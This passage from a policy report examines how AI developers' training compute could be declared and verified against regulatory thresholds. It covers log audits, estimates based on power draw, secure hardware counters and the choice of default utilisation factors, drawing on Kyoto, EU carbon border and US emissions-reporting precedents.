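Only 1% of the time is unexplained. The default method assumes the chips ran at their 16-bit peak during those hours, which gives an upper bound of about 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP. If the counted jobs ran at 33% utilisation, they used about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, so the unexplained hours could add at most about 3%. The auditor could make the same calculation for the other jobs if their stated purpose seemed doubtful.

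The sample in the fifth step can be small. If utilisation varies between chip-hours with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, 400 independent draws give the average to within about 0.8 points, 19 times out of 20. At an average of 33%, that is a relative error of about 2.4%. Chips in the same job tend to speed up and slow down together, so the auditor should spread the draws over many hours.

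Even an audited figure is approximate. Erben and colleagues point out that drivers, compilers and the chip's instruction set all affect the final count, and they recommend allowing a margin of error.

### Jobs that share a chip

The scheduler log shows which job was running at any moment, so jobs that take turns on a chip are easy to separate. Jobs that run at the same time are much harder to separate, because the activity counters measure the whole chip and, according to Nvidia's documentation, do not show which part of a program caused a reading. If a chip trains one model while generating text with another, each counter gives one figure for both.

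Some Nvidia GPUs can be split into as many as seven partitions, and the monitoring software gives readings for each, but these readings are not always right. In the Nvidia forum post *DCGM_FI_PROF_SM_ACTIVE is showing a value higher than 100% for MIG devices*, a user who had split a GPU in two found an activity of 129% in one partition and 98% in the other, although activity is a fraction of time and cannot exceed 100%. The post concerns general processor activity on one machine, and Tensor Core readings may be more reliable, but an auditor would want to test partitioned chips with a known workload before accepting their logs.

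If the developer cannot separate the jobs, the simplest rule is to count everything the shared chip does towards the declared project, as suggested for the default method.

### Estimating operations from power

A treaty may have to work between countries that won't show each other their training logs. Power readings reveal much less about a model than logs do, and Enskat and Wiesner found that power follows utilisation quite closely. In almost 3,000 training runs on six types of GPU, the relationship between model utilisation and power was linear on each type.

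The slope of the line ranged from 1.2 watts per percentage point of utilisation on an AMD MI210 to 4.5 on an A100. A 20-watt error would therefore change the estimated utilisation by about 4 points on the A100 and 17 on the MI210, so each type of chip needs its own calibration. Power is also a poor guide to utilisation when the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory. When the chips processed one text at a time, utilisation was below 1.3%, yet they drew about 60% as much power as with 128 texts. Estimates based on power would therefore overstate operations for work such as generating text one token at a time, which is a large part of reinforcement learning.

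In an experiment published in 2026, a researcher tried to estimate operations on two linked V100s, an older Nvidia chip. The estimator used the power draw of both chips, their memory activity and the traffic between them, but had no access to the training code. The researcher compared its estimates with the count from PyTorch's counter, which served as the correct answer. The work extended *Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, the same researcher's test on a small single-board computer.

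The researcher ran 88 configurations of a small language model ten times each. In each of 200 rounds, the researcher calibrated the estimator on a random two thirds of the configurations and tested it on the rest. A linear formula with all three signals had a median error of 15.1% on the held-out workloads. Using power alone reduced the error to 12.9%, and a small neural network that used all the signals reduced it to 10.4%. The error rose under adversarial conditions.

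A median error of 10.4% is well within the European Commission's 30% margin, and it is encouraging that power was the only signal a simple formula needed. But half of the workloads had larger errors, and there are several reasons to expect worse results in a large cluster:

- The models were at most 2,048 numbers wide and trained on random tokens. Each chip held a complete copy, whereas developers of large models split them across many chips.
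- All the runs used 16-bit numbers, while newer chips also train in 8-bit and 4-bit. The energy per operation is likely to differ between formats.
- The researcher kept only configurations in which both chips were active at least 80% of the time on average.
- Having more chips does not average the error away. If the estimator is 20% too low for a particular model on one chip, it will probably be about 20% too low on all the chips training that model.

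Calibrating on the declared run would help with most of these. The developer could run a software counter for a short period under supervision, and the reviewer could use the power readings from that period to interpret those from the rest of the run. Enskat and Wiesner's error fell from about 10% to 1% when they fitted a separate line for each combination of chip, number format and batch size (the number of texts processed at once). That 1% is probably optimistic, because they fitted each line to only six configurations and did not test it on new ones.

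Power is therefore better suited to checking a declaration than to producing one. A power-based estimate with an error of 10–15% would not settle a case near the threshold, but it could expose a declared total that is wrong by a factor of three.

### Secure counting in hardware

All the logs above pass through software that the developer or its cloud provider controls. Several groups have proposed chips that count their own operations in a way the owner cannot secretly change. Ansari compares three designs:

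- **Many small security blocks.** Each block holds an allowance that decreases as the chip works, and the chip needs a new licence when it runs out. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. There is no single part to break, but the blocks are physically exposed across the chip.
- **A separate guarantee processor.** An auxiliary processor in a tamper-proof enclosure monitors the instructions and data that go into and out of the AI chip. The enclosure is easier to protect, but everything depends on one component, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.
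- **The existing performance counters.** This is the cheapest design because the counters are already on the chip. Ansari considers it the weakest, since the makers designed the counters for debugging and firmware can access them.

Ansari suggests using adapted counters for domestic rules where cloud providers cooperate, and enclosed processors for treaties.

On-chip metering was not ready in 2026. Ansari rates it as "requires R&D", the second lowest of four levels, and notes the lack of working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop it, and that it would take another 4 years to become sufficiently widespread. If work started at the end of 2026, it would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari rates cloud billing records as deployable now, and power monitoring too if the aim is only coarse detection.

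Petrie and Aarne (2025) reach a similar figure by another route in *Part II* of a study of the guarantee processor. They estimate that adding the hardware to all leading chip designs would take 1 to 4 years, and that older chips would stop being useful at the frontier after another 2.7 to 3.9 years, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. Their goal was to have the system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. Even if a chip maker had started when they published in April 2025, the shortest estimate would run until around the start of 2029.

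Petrie and Aarne therefore look for ways to adapt existing chips. One is to replace the network controller, which a chip uses to exchange data with other chips, with a version that contains the guarantee processor. New firmware would be faster, but chip makers would have to sign it, and a skilled attacker with physical access might get around it. The quickest option is software on the server's main processor that produces signed evidence of what ran. They report that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were already working on this in 2025. They think it is enough for verifying past training that tampering with many chips would leave visible traces.

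A secure counter could show that nobody had altered a chip's operation count, but that count would still include recomputation and padding. To deduct them, the declarant would also need trustworthy evidence about the training software. Without that evidence, the secure count would be an upper bound on the operations that should be counted, though usually a much lower one than the default total.

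## Choosing how high to set the default factor

Earlier sections assumed a default utilisation of 100%. Rule-makers could instead choose a typical value, so that overestimates and underestimates roughly cancel out across many declarations. They could also choose a high percentile of real utilisation, which most runs stay below. The best choice depends on how widely real utilisation varies and on whether developers may declare their own figure instead of the default.

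### Published utilisation figures

Erben and colleagues take their utilisation range for language models, 20% to 60%, from a 2022 paper. The table adds figures for runs discussed in earlier sections. Where a developer published only its hours, utilisation is the calculated total divided by the default total.

| Run | Year | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Trillion-parameter model with selective recomputation | 2022 | 56% |
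| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 33% of the 16-bit peak, 17% of the 8-bit peak |
| Llama 3.2 3B and 1B | 2024 | 11% and 5%, probably because the hours include other work |
| Beam model, including restarts | 2026 | 18% |
| Average of 608 production training jobs | 2026 | 25% |

Both of the 2026 figures are near the bottom of the older range or below it. Two figures are too few to show a trend, but they suggest that 40% or 50% would be high for a typical run. Published figures may also overstate typical utilization, since developers with low utilization have little reason to publish it. Any default below 100% has to specify the peak throughput it refers to, because the choice of number format alone halves DeepSeek-V3's figure.

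Reinforcement learning probably lowers utilisation further, since generating text keeps chips waiting for memory. Published reports rarely give a separate utilisation for it, but the effect on a whole project is easy to calculate. If a share g of the operations goes into generating text at utilisation a, and the rest runs at utilisation b, then

overall utilisation = 1 ÷ (g/a + (1 − g)/b).

In the experiment with an 8.19-billion-parameter agent described earlier, generation accounted for 89% of the operations. Assuming 5% utilisation for generation and 35% for the rest, overall utilisation is 5.5%, and a default of 100% would overstate the total 18 times. If utilisation for generation were 15%, the default would overstate the total about six times. If generation accounts for only 1% of a project's operations, however, 5% utilisation for generation lowers overall utilisation only from 35%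 to 33%.

### A worked comparison of the choices

The following illustration assumes that utilisation has a log-normal distribution (its logarithm follows a bell curve), with a median of 38% and a standard deviation of 0.30 for the logarithm. These assumptions put about 92% of runs between 20% and 60%, which fits the older range, though the median is probably too high for recent runs.

A percentile of this distribution is

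0.38 × e^(0.30 × z),

where z is 0.674 for the 75th percentile and 1.645 for the 95th. This gives defaults of about 0.47 and 0.62. The median run is then overstated by a factor of 1.2 or 1.6, compared with 2.6 at a default of 100%.

| Default utilisation | Median run overstated by a factor of | Chance that a run at half the threshold lands above it | Chance that a run 25% over the threshold lands below it | Shortfall in the declared total if developers choose the lower figure |
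|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 (median) | 1.0 | 1% | 23% | 14% |
| 0.47 (75th percentile) | 1.2 | 5% | 8% | 6% |
| 0.62 (95th percentile) | 1.6 | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.00 (physical limit) | 2.6 | 82% | 0% | 0% |

The two middle columns are for developers who use the default. The last column assumes that every developer knows its utilisation and declares the lower of the default and measured totals, and that all runs have the same hardware-hours and peak throughput.

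By this table, the 95th percentile looks like a good compromise. It misses hardly any runs that are clearly above the threshold, and it wrongly includes far fewer than a default of 100% does. But nobody has the data to calculate it reliably. If the true median were 0.25 and the spread 0.50, which may be closer to the truth for small developers, the 95th percentile would be 0.57. That is close to 0.62, but it would overstate the median run by a factor of 2.3 instead of 1.6. A default of 100% would overstate it by a factor of four.

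### Why a typical value invites selective reporting

The advantage of a typical value is that the declared figure is usually roughly right. Erben and colleagues cite a finding that hardware-based estimates and calculations from the model's design agree within a factor of two, even when some inputs are guesses. If every developer had to use the same typical value, many errors would also cancel in the total.

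The errors from an average default stop cancelling once developers can choose which method to use. Suppose two firms each use a million H100-hours, or 3.56 × 10^24 FLOP each at the 16-bit peak. Firm A's utilisation is 25% and firm B's is 55%, so a default of 40% equals their average.

| | True compute | Both use the default | Each declares the lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 0.89 × 10^24 | 1.42 × 10^24 | 0.89 × 10^24 |
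| Firm B | 1.96 × 10^24 | 1.42 × 10^24 | 1.42 × 10^24 |
| **Total** | **2.85 × 10^24** | **2.85 × 10^24** | **2.31 × 10^24** |

Firm A measures because this lowers its figure. Firm B does not disclose its logs and uses the default. Neither has lied, but the total is 19% too low. If a duty began at 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, firm B would also have avoided it.

The same problem arose in the Clean Development Mechanism, a Kyoto Protocol scheme that gave credits for cutting emissions in developing countries. The CDM Meth Panel, which advised the scheme on methods, warned in its *Thirty-second meeting Report* of a "perverse incentive" for projects to use default values when these would earn more credits, even if they had, or could easily get, their own data. The panel proposed letting projects choose between measuring and a deliberately unfavourable default.

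Selective reporting would also distort the next default. Suppose an authority sets the default at the 75th percentile of utilisation, 0.47, and later recalculates it from measured declarations. Only developers below 0.47 had a reason to measure, so the 75th percentile of their figures is 0.40. After another round it is 0.36, which is below the true median, although nobody's utilisation has changed. To use a percentile, an authority would need data from a random sample or from developers who must all report their logs.

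A default of 100% removes any incentive to hide a measurement, because a correct measurement can never exceed it. A developer with a utilisation of 38% can lower its declared total by 62% by measuring. With any lower default d, a run could understate its compute by up to 1 − d. For a default set at the 95th percentile, this maximum is 38%, although only a run at full utilisation would reach it. A default of 100% also needs no survey and does not go out of date when software improves.

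### Runs wrongly placed above a threshold

A 100% default causes many false alarms. At a utilisation of 38%, any run that used more than 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP would be declared as above the EU's threshold of 10^25. For the project dominated by reinforcement learning, with an overall utilisation of 5.5%, that cutoff falls to 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The number of runs this affects depends on how many are just below the threshold. If nobody measured, and halving the threshold would double the number of runs above it, a default of 100% would place about 2.8 times as many runs above the threshold as actually exceed it. A default at the 75th percentile would place about 1.3 times as many.

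Raising the threshold to compensate for a high default factor does not help, because comparing default totals at 100% with a threshold of 2.6 × 10^25 gives the same result as comparing default totals at 38% with a threshold of 10^25. Raising the threshold also brings back the incentive for selective reporting.

### Kyoto adjustments

The Kyoto Protocol limited the emissions of industrialised countries, and its expert reviewers could replace faulty figures in a country's emissions inventory. The parties adopted the rules for these adjustments in a 2005 decision published by the UNFCCC, the UN climate convention. Reviewers first had to give the country a chance to correct the problem. If the country did not, they calculated a new estimate, using the IPCC's tier 1 method if possible, and multiplied it by a conservativeness factor.

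The factor depends on how uncertain the estimate is. The rules use the 75th percentile of an assumed log-normal distribution for a year in which the limit applies, and the 25th percentile for the base year, from which the limit is calculated.

| Uncertainty of the estimate | Value assigned to the band | Factor for a year under the limit | Factor for the base year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 7% | 1.02 | 0.98 |
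| 10–30% | 20% | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| 30–50% | 40% | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| 50–100% | 75% | 1.21 | 0.82 |
| Over 100% | 150% | 1.37 | 0.73 |

The decision does not print a formula, but one that reproduces the third column is

factor = (1 + U)^0.344,

where U is the value assigned to the band. The exponent is 0.674 ÷ 1.96, which converts the upper end of a 95% range into a 75th percentile. The parties revised the tables in 2015 for the protocol's second period, and the revised UNFCCC tables use the same values.

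Three other rules would be useful for compute. The first is that reviewers replaced only the faulty component where they could. For methane from cattle digestion, the conservative factor is 1.12 for the emission factor and only 1.02 for the number of animals, which countries usually know well. If reviewers rejected the emission factor for the herd of 1,000 cows described earlier, they would keep the head count and multiply it by the default of 100 kg per cow and by 1.12, which gives 112 tonnes.

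The same rule would greatly reduce the overstatement caused by a default of 100%. Suppose a developer's logs show 35% utilisation for 90% of its hardware-hours, and the logs for the rest are missing. Applying 100% only to the hours without logs gives an overall utilisation of 41.5%. If the chips ran at 35% throughout, this is 19% too high, whereas applying the default to the whole run would give almost three times the true total.

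Second, an adjustment for a year covered by the limit could never lower the country's submitted figure. If the country had reported 120 tonnes for the herd, the figure would have stayed at 120. In a compute scheme with a default below 100%, the same rule would stop a developer from submitting a poor measurement in the hope that the reviewer would replace it with a lower default.

Reviewers could also use another approach if they thought the standard factor gave a result that was not conservative, or was far too conservative, and documented the technical reason. A project with a lot of reinforcement learning would be an obvious case.

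Kyoto's method gives a default well below 100% in the illustration. A log-normal spread of 0.30 corresponds to an uncertainty of about 80%, so the factor is 1.21 and the default is 0.38 × 1.21 ≈ 0.46. About a quarter of runs would exceed it. This was acceptable under Kyoto because a country, unlike a developer that may freely choose the default method, did not choose the adjustment as an alternative to reporting. Under the decision, adjustments do not replace the duty to estimate emissions, and reviewers had to record how large the adjustments were and how often the same problem had come up before.

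### Mark-ups in the EU's carbon border rules

The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism charges importers for the emissions from making goods such as steel, cement and fertilisers. An importer can use verified data from the factory or a default value for the product and country. A mark-up raises most default values by 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *How the EU's New Default Emissions Values Under CBAM Impact US Exporters* (2026).

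Suppose an importer brings in 1,000 tonnes of steel with a default value of 2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne. The price in the second quarter of 2026 was €75.28 per tonne of CO2, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026). At that price, the importer would owe about €151,000 without a mark-up, before any deduction for free allowances. The mark-up would add about €15,000 in 2026 and, at the same price, about €45,000 from 2028.

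The Norwegian legal website Europalov reproduces the official reasons for the mark-up on default values in *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2025/2621* (2025). The default values are mostly national averages, so a factory dirtier than average would gain by using them. The mark-up is meant to cover such factories. The European Commission found it hard to verify data from individual factories abroad, so it based the mark-up on how much factories in the EU differ from their own average. It phased the mark-up in to avoid sudden price rises and because there might be too few verifiers at first.

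That worry was justified. Van Bael & Bellis report that by July 2026 only seven EU countries had agreed to accredit verifiers from outside the EU, and only four of those were accepting applications. A high default is meant to push people towards better data, but if nobody is available to check the data, it becomes just a surcharge.

The rules have several exceptions and special cases:

- **Fertilisers** have a mark-up of only 1%. S&P Global's *Fertilizer goods gain lower markups to default values, to curb price increases* (2025) explains the reason in its title. The producers' association Fertilizers Europe (2025) objected that such a low mark-up would significantly weaken the mechanism.
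- **Imported electricity** has no mark-up. The European Commission uses an average of emission factors over five years.
- **Materials of unknown origin** get the default of the country with the highest emissions for that material. Otherwise an importer could escape a high default by claiming not to know where the material came from. The rule suggested earlier for invoices that do not name the chip version has the same purpose.

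Some defaults were already high before the mark-up. In *Draft CBAM default values act clarifies revision logic*, the steel distributors' association EUROMETAL reports that the European Commission used the 90th percentile for some steel products, but only where it had more than 30 data points, the country supplied more than 3% of imports, and the change raised the default. Before this revision, EU steelmakers had said the defaults were too low and importers had said they were too high. The outcome seemed to favour the steelmakers. O'Melveny cites a complaint that the values for US steel are consistently above the US government's estimates.

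A default can be too high. The European Commission's defaults for imported electricity reflected only power from fossil fuels. In its *Proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the Commission concluded that these defaults might overstate the emissions of countries with fairly clean power and that the rules discouraged trade in low-carbon electricity. Similarly, a compute default that ignores generation could discourage developers from using reinforcement learning, even where it needs few operations.

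A July 2026 regulation also fixed missing and incorrect production-route codes in the tables (Europalov, *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1740*, 2026) and corrected default values (European Commission, *CBAM legislation and guidance*). A full revision of the values and mark-ups is due by December 2027. EU lawmakers reached a provisional deal on 1 December 2026 to strengthen the mechanism (Council of the EU, *Carbon border adjustment mechanism*, 2026). The deal adds 417 steel- and aluminium-intensive products from January 2028 (Silva, *EU widens CBAM to 417 downstream goods, retains safeguard clause*, 2026).

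### How far the precedents apply to compute

Adding the EU's mark-ups to the illustration's median of 0.38 gives defaults of 0.42, 0.46 and 0.49, at about the 62nd, 73rd and 81st percentiles. Kyoto's method also gives 0.46, and the 0.50 that the European Commission assumed in its AI guidelines is at about the 82nd percentile. These precedents suggest a default slightly under 0.50. With that default, developers would be better off not measuring for roughly one run in four or five.

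There are two reasons to set a higher default for compute. First, a default that is slightly too low may let a developer fall just under a threshold and escape a duty altogether, whereas an importer whose default is 5% too low pays only about 5% too little. Second, utilisation has a natural maximum of 100% that could serve as a default, while emission factors have no natural maximum that would be useful as one.

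A default factor of 100% seems right for a duty to notify an authority, since a developer who is wrongly flagged can submit a calculated total. For a prohibition, the default total should only trigger a closer review. If auditors are scarce at first, the rules could start at around 60% and set a date for moving to 100%, much as the EU phased in its mark-ups.

A single default with documented exceptions would be easier to police than separate defaults for different kinds of work. Separate defaults, such as 60% for pre-training and 20% for reinforcement learning, would reduce the largest overstatements, but they would also reward developers for labelling pre-training as something else. The EU has the same problem because its defaults differ by country. Van Bael & Bellis describe draft rules against "artificially adjusting the supply chains" to get lower default values, and the Council wanted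 to let the European Commission respond by temporarily applying another country's default.

### When cuts are measured from a declared baseline

A high default is conservative only when a high figure is bad for the declarant. This holds under the treaty proposals described earlier because their compute thresholds are absolute. If a treaty instead required countries to cut their training compute by some percentage from a past year, a high figure for that year would help the declarant.

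Suppose a country used 4 × 10^25 FLOP in the baseline year, at a utilisation of 40%. With a default utilisation of 100%, it declares 10^26 FLOP. If the treaty requires it to halve this figure, its new limit is 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the country then switches from the default to measured utilisation, it can use a quarter more compute than in the baseline year while reporting a 50% cut.

This is why Kyoto's factors for the base year are below 1. An adjustment also could not raise a country's submitted base-year figure, and no later estimate could replace the adjustment once the parties had used it to set the country's limit. The Clean Development Mechanism's advisers applied the same logic to credits, which depend on the gap between a baseline and actual emissions. They proposed multiplying the estimated cut by 0.893 if its uncertainty was between 30% and 50%, so a project with an estimated cut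 of 1,000 tonnes would get credit for 893 tonnes.

For compute, the baseline would need a low default. The physical limit doesn't provide a useful one because utilisation can be close to zero, so the rules would have to use a low percentile despite the poor data. In the illustration, the 25th percentile is 0.31, which gives the country a baseline of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP and a limit of about 1.6 × 10^25, a real cut of 61%. A country that finds this too harsh could submit measurements for the baseline year, but only if its developers kept the logs.

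Using the same default in both years does not fully solve the problem either. If a country halved its hardware-hours and raised its utilisation from 40% to 60%, its declared compute would fall by half, but the number of operations would fall by only a quarter.

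## Deciding who may use each method

Assuming 100% utilisation can only overstate compute, so a developer whose default total is below the threshold needs no further evidence, as long as it counted all its chip-hours and used the right peak throughput. If the default total is above the threshold, the developer may really have crossed it, or its chips may have idled a lot. The rules have to give the developer a way to show which.

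### A decision procedure

The procedure below is an illustration for a single threshold, using the three methods from earlier sections.

1. The declarant calculates its default total from all the hours assigned to the project.
2. If this total is below the threshold, the declarant reports it, keeps its records and is done.
3. Otherwise the declarant either accepts the classification and its duties or submits a calculated total by a deadline, say within 60 days.
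4. The declarant adds a margin of error to the calculated total. If the sum is below the threshold and the reviewer accepts the evidence, the project counts as below.
5. If the sum is still too high, the declarant accepts the classification or submits a measured total, which needs a smaller margin.
6. If the deadline passes without an acceptable figure, the default total stands.

An H100 can do 3.56 × 10^18 operations in an hour at its 16-bit peak, so a default total reaches 10^25 FLOP after 2.81 million hardware-hours, or about 1,300 chips running for 90 days. At the 8-bit peak, the total reaches 10^25 FLOP in half as many hours.

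The table shows the procedure applied to three hypothetical declarants that train in 16-bit precision. The margins are 30% for the calculated method, as in the European Commission's AI guidelines, and an assumed 5% for the measured method.

| | University group | Mid-sized company | Large developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and time | 64 H100s, 60 days | 4,096 H100s, 70 days | 30,000 H100s, 90 days |
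| Hardware-hours | 92,160 | 6.88 million | 64.8 million |
| Default total | 3.3 × 10^23 | 2.45 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| Calculated total, then with margin | Not needed | 8.4 × 10^24, then 1.09 × 10^25 | Not needed |
| Measured total, then with margin | Not needed | 8.8 × 10^24, then 9.2 × 10^24 | Not needed |
| Result for a threshold of 10^25 | Below | Below | Above |

The university group needs only one bill and one multiplication to declare its compute. The large developer accepts being classified as above the threshold, because its training compute would be below it only if its chips had run at less than 4.3% of their peak.

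The company has the most work to do. It trained a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens, which is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by the short formula. That is below the threshold, but adding the margin puts it above. The company can show that it is below only by using audited logs, which include attention. Without them, it would have to accept duties for a model that used 12% less compute than the threshold.

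A better method can change the result only within a certain range. If utilisation is at least 20%, the bottom of Erben and colleagues' range, a project whose default total is more than five times the threshold must actually be above the threshold. Reviewers could ask for logs from anyone who claims otherwise. They shouldn't reject such claims outright, because a project that is mostly reinforcement learning could have a utilisation of 5.5%, which would put it below the threshold even if its default total were 18 times the threshold.

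Each threshold requires a separate run of the procedure. At 35% utilisation, the large developer used about 8.1 × 10^25 operations, which is far above the EU's threshold but below California's 10^26. It would therefore need a better method than the default to stay outside California's rules.

### The US option for small power units

US regulators already use a similar procedure for air pollution. Large power plants generally have to measure their emissions with continuous monitors, but 40 CFR 75.19 gives small gas- and oil-fired units another option. The current text is in the eCFR's *Optional SO2, NOX, and CO2 emissions calculation for low mass emissions units*. Under the Acid Rain Program, a unit qualifies if it emits no more than 25 tons of sulphur dioxide and less than 100 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Its operator can then calculate

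emissions = operating hours × maximum rated heat input × default emission rate.

Take a gas turbine with a maximum rating of 500 million Btu (a unit of heat) per hour that runs for 300 hours a year. The default rate for nitrogen oxides is 0.7 pounds per million Btu, so the operator reports

300 × 500 × 0.7 = 105,000 pounds, or 52.5 tons.

The formula counts every hour as full load, even though the turbine may have run at half load for most of them, just as the default method counts every chip-hour as fully used. The turbine can therefore run for 571 hours a year before it reaches the cap.

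If records do not show which fuel the unit burned, the operator must use the highest rate for any fuel it can burn. For 300 hours on pipeline gas, the turbine's sulphur dioxide emissions are 90 pounds. If it can also burn diesel and the fuel records for the whole period are missing, the figure is 37.5 tons, and the unit would no longer qualify for the simple method solely because of the missing records.

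An operator who finds the default rate too high can have the unit tested. The operator then generally uses the highest average rate measured at any load, and must usually repeat the test every five years. If the tested rate were 0.2 pounds per million Btu, the turbine's calculated nitrogen oxide emissions would fall from 52.5 to 15 tons. Operators may also replace the maximum rating with the fuel use shown on their bills, if they buy the fuel from an unaffiliated company. The same condition would make sense for cloud bills.

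Getting a lower maximum rating is much harder. The operator has to petition the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and show that modifications have permanently limited the unit's capacity, so simply running the unit below capacity does not qualify.

A unit that exceeds the cap can no longer use the simple method. Its operator must install monitors and report data from them by the end of the following calendar year. If the operator misses this deadline, it must report the maximum potential values for every operating hour until the monitors are in place. The unit can return to the simple method only after at least three full years of monitored data show emissions under the cap.

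EPA was cautious about who could use the option. It first set a cap of 50 tons for nitrogen oxides, then raised it to just under 100 after collecting much more data (EPA, 2002). It also checks that units with exemptions or simplified methods account for only a tiny share of all emissions. In 1998, it set the limit for that share at 1%.

### Where the comparison with a power unit fails

| Rule for power units | Equivalent for compute | Difference |
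|---|---|---|
| Hours × maximum rated heat input × default emission rate | Hardware-hours × peak throughput × 100% | Compute needs no emission rate, because operations are already the quantity that developers report |
| Highest rate for any possible fuel if fuel records are missing | Peak of the fastest number format the chip supports | Little difference |
| Lower rating only after a permanent change to the unit | Lower peak only for chips with a permanent hardware limit | An operator can easily undo a software limit on a chip |
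| Annual cap | Threshold for one model | Emissions start again from zero each year, while a model's compute accumulates |
| Monitors after the unit exceeds the cap | Logs after the default total exceeds the threshold | The training run may be over by then |
| Maximum values if the monitors are late | The default total stands | The default already assumes the maximum, so delay brings no further penalty |
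| Three years of monitored data before returning | Several audited declarations before returning | A developer may train few large models, and the next may be ten times larger |

The most serious difference is timing. A power unit that exceeds its cap this year will probably run next year too, so monitors installed late are still useful. A training run happens once and can't be metered afterwards, so anyone who might need the measured method has to keep logs from the first hour.

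In this respect a computing cluster resembles a power unit more than a training run does. It operates for years with much the same hardware, and its operator can install metering before any particular project starts. About 320 H100s running at full speed perform 10^25 FLOP in a year. An authority could require operators of clusters larger than this to record chip activity permanently, so that the readings exist if a customer later needs them. Developers would still have to declare by project, because one cluster can serve many projects and one project can use several clusters.

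The three-year rule could apply to developers who have made errors. A developer that left out a site or misread its server-hours might have to submit audited logs for its next three projects before using the default method again. This seems reasonable for a firm that trains several models a year, but it would amount to a permanent ban for a university group with one large project every few years.

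### Estimates made before training starts

Power plant regulators also have to classify units with no emissions history. Under the US option, the operator of a new unit can submit three years of projected emissions. If a unit's past emissions were too high, its operator can still qualify by accepting an enforceable permit limit on future operating hours.

Developers could accept the same kind of limit. For a threshold of 10^25, a developer using H100s in 16-bit would agree to use at most 2.8 million hardware-hours. The cloud provider would warn both the developer and the authority as the project approached that limit. A developer that uses the calculated method could instead commit to a number of training tokens, which it normally decides before the run.

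Projections need room for error. Suppose a developer plans 2.4 million H100-hours, for a default total of 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If restarts and repeated work add 20%, the total is 1.03 × 10^25. The developer is now over the threshold with most of the money spent, and without logs it has to rely on the calculated method, which may not be enough.

A simple precaution would be to require the minimum log from every project with a projected default total above half the threshold. The developer would update its projection whenever it added chips, extended the run or moved to a smaller number format. Moving to a smaller format resembles changing the fuel at a US power unit. If the simple method does not allow the new fuel, the unit can no longer use that method from the first hour it burns the fuel, and the operator is supposed to have monitors ready beforehand.

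### EU rules that demand more from larger plants

The EU emissions trading system requires companies to surrender an allowance for every tonne of greenhouse gas they emit. Its monitoring rules (EUR-Lex, 2025) assign each installation to a category by its average annual emissions, and larger installations must report more accurate figures. The table gives the requirements for an installation's main sources under the calculation-based method.

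| Installation | Average annual emissions | Required tier | Relief if this is infeasible or costs too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low emissions | Under 25,000 tonnes | Tier 1, unless a higher tier takes no extra effort | Not needed |
| Category A | Up to 50,000 tonnes | A fixed list of minimum tiers | Up to two tiers lower |
| Category B | Over 50,000 and up to 500,000 tonnes | Highest | Up to two tiers lower |
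| Category C | Over 500,000 tonnes | Highest | One tier lower |

Tier 1 is always the lowest. For fuel quantities, each tier sets a limit on uncertainty. The European Commission's *The Monitoring and Reporting Regulation* (2021) gives the example of a category C plant that burns 280,000 tonnes of coal a year and has to know this quantity to within 1.5%, or 4,200 tonnes.

An operator can ask for a lower tier if the required one would incur unreasonable costs. The authority treats costs as unreasonable if they exceed the benefit, which for better metering is

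benefit = €80 × annual emissions × reduction in uncertainty.

In guidance from January 2025, the European Commission gives the example of an operator replacing a worn-out meter. A better model costs €30,000 more and lasts five years, so the extra cost is €6,000 a year. It would allow the operator to meet a tier with a limit of 2.5%, while the cheaper model has an uncertainty of 2.8%. The source emits 120,000 tonnes a year, so the benefit is

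€80 × 120,000 × 0.003 = €28,800.

The operator therefore has to buy the better meter. Improvements that cost up to €4,000 a year in total always count as reasonable. For installations with low emissions, the limit is €1,000.

Neither the size categories nor the cost test transfers well to a compute threshold. In emissions trading, every tonne costs money. A 1% error at a plant that emits a million tonnes is worth €800,000 at the reference price, so it makes sense to set the strictest requirements for the largest plants. Under a threshold, a 1% error in the large developer's total has no consequences, while an error of a few per cent could change the mid-sized company's classification. Accuracy matters most near the threshold, whatever the size of the developer. Size categories would make more sense if an authority wanted to charge for compute or limit a country's total.

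The cost test has no obvious equivalent for training compute because operations have no reference price. It is also less necessary. The EU forces operators to use higher tiers, so it needs the test to decide when to stop. With a default of 100%, a developer that stays on the default method bears the overstatement itself, so it can decide whether a better figure is worth the cost.

One EU rule resembles a default utilisation of 100%. Any installation may use tier 1 for the oxidation factor (the share of a fuel's carbon that burns), which normally means assuming 100%. This cautious assumption usually adds very little to the emissions total because most fuels burn almost completely, whereas assuming 100% utilisation can triple the compute total.

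The EU also makes an exception for a single year over the limit. A category A plant that emits 51,000 tonnes in one year can keep its category if it stayed under the limit in the previous five years and shows that it will not exceed it again. Compute rules could not copy this exception, since a single training run is enough to produce the model that the threshold was meant to catch.

### Different methods for different phases

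EU operators may combine methods within one installation with the authority's approval, provided the combination leaves no gaps and counts nothing twice. Combining methods would also be useful for AI projects, where records are often much better for the main training run than for the rest. The totals for the invented project below are in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| Phase | H100-hours | Default total | Method chosen | Declared |
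|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4.0 million | 14.2 | Calculated, 5.0 plus a 30% margin | 6.5 |
| Generating synthetic data | 0.3 million | 1.1 | Default | 1.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 million | 1.8 | Default | 1.8 |
| **Total** | **4.8 million** | **17.1** | | **9.4** |

The developer gets below 10^25 by improving the figure for one phase. It doesn't need separate counts of the tokens generated and the tokens trained on in reinforcement learning, and those counts may be hard to reconstruct. The margin applies only to the calculated part, because the default totals are already upper bounds.

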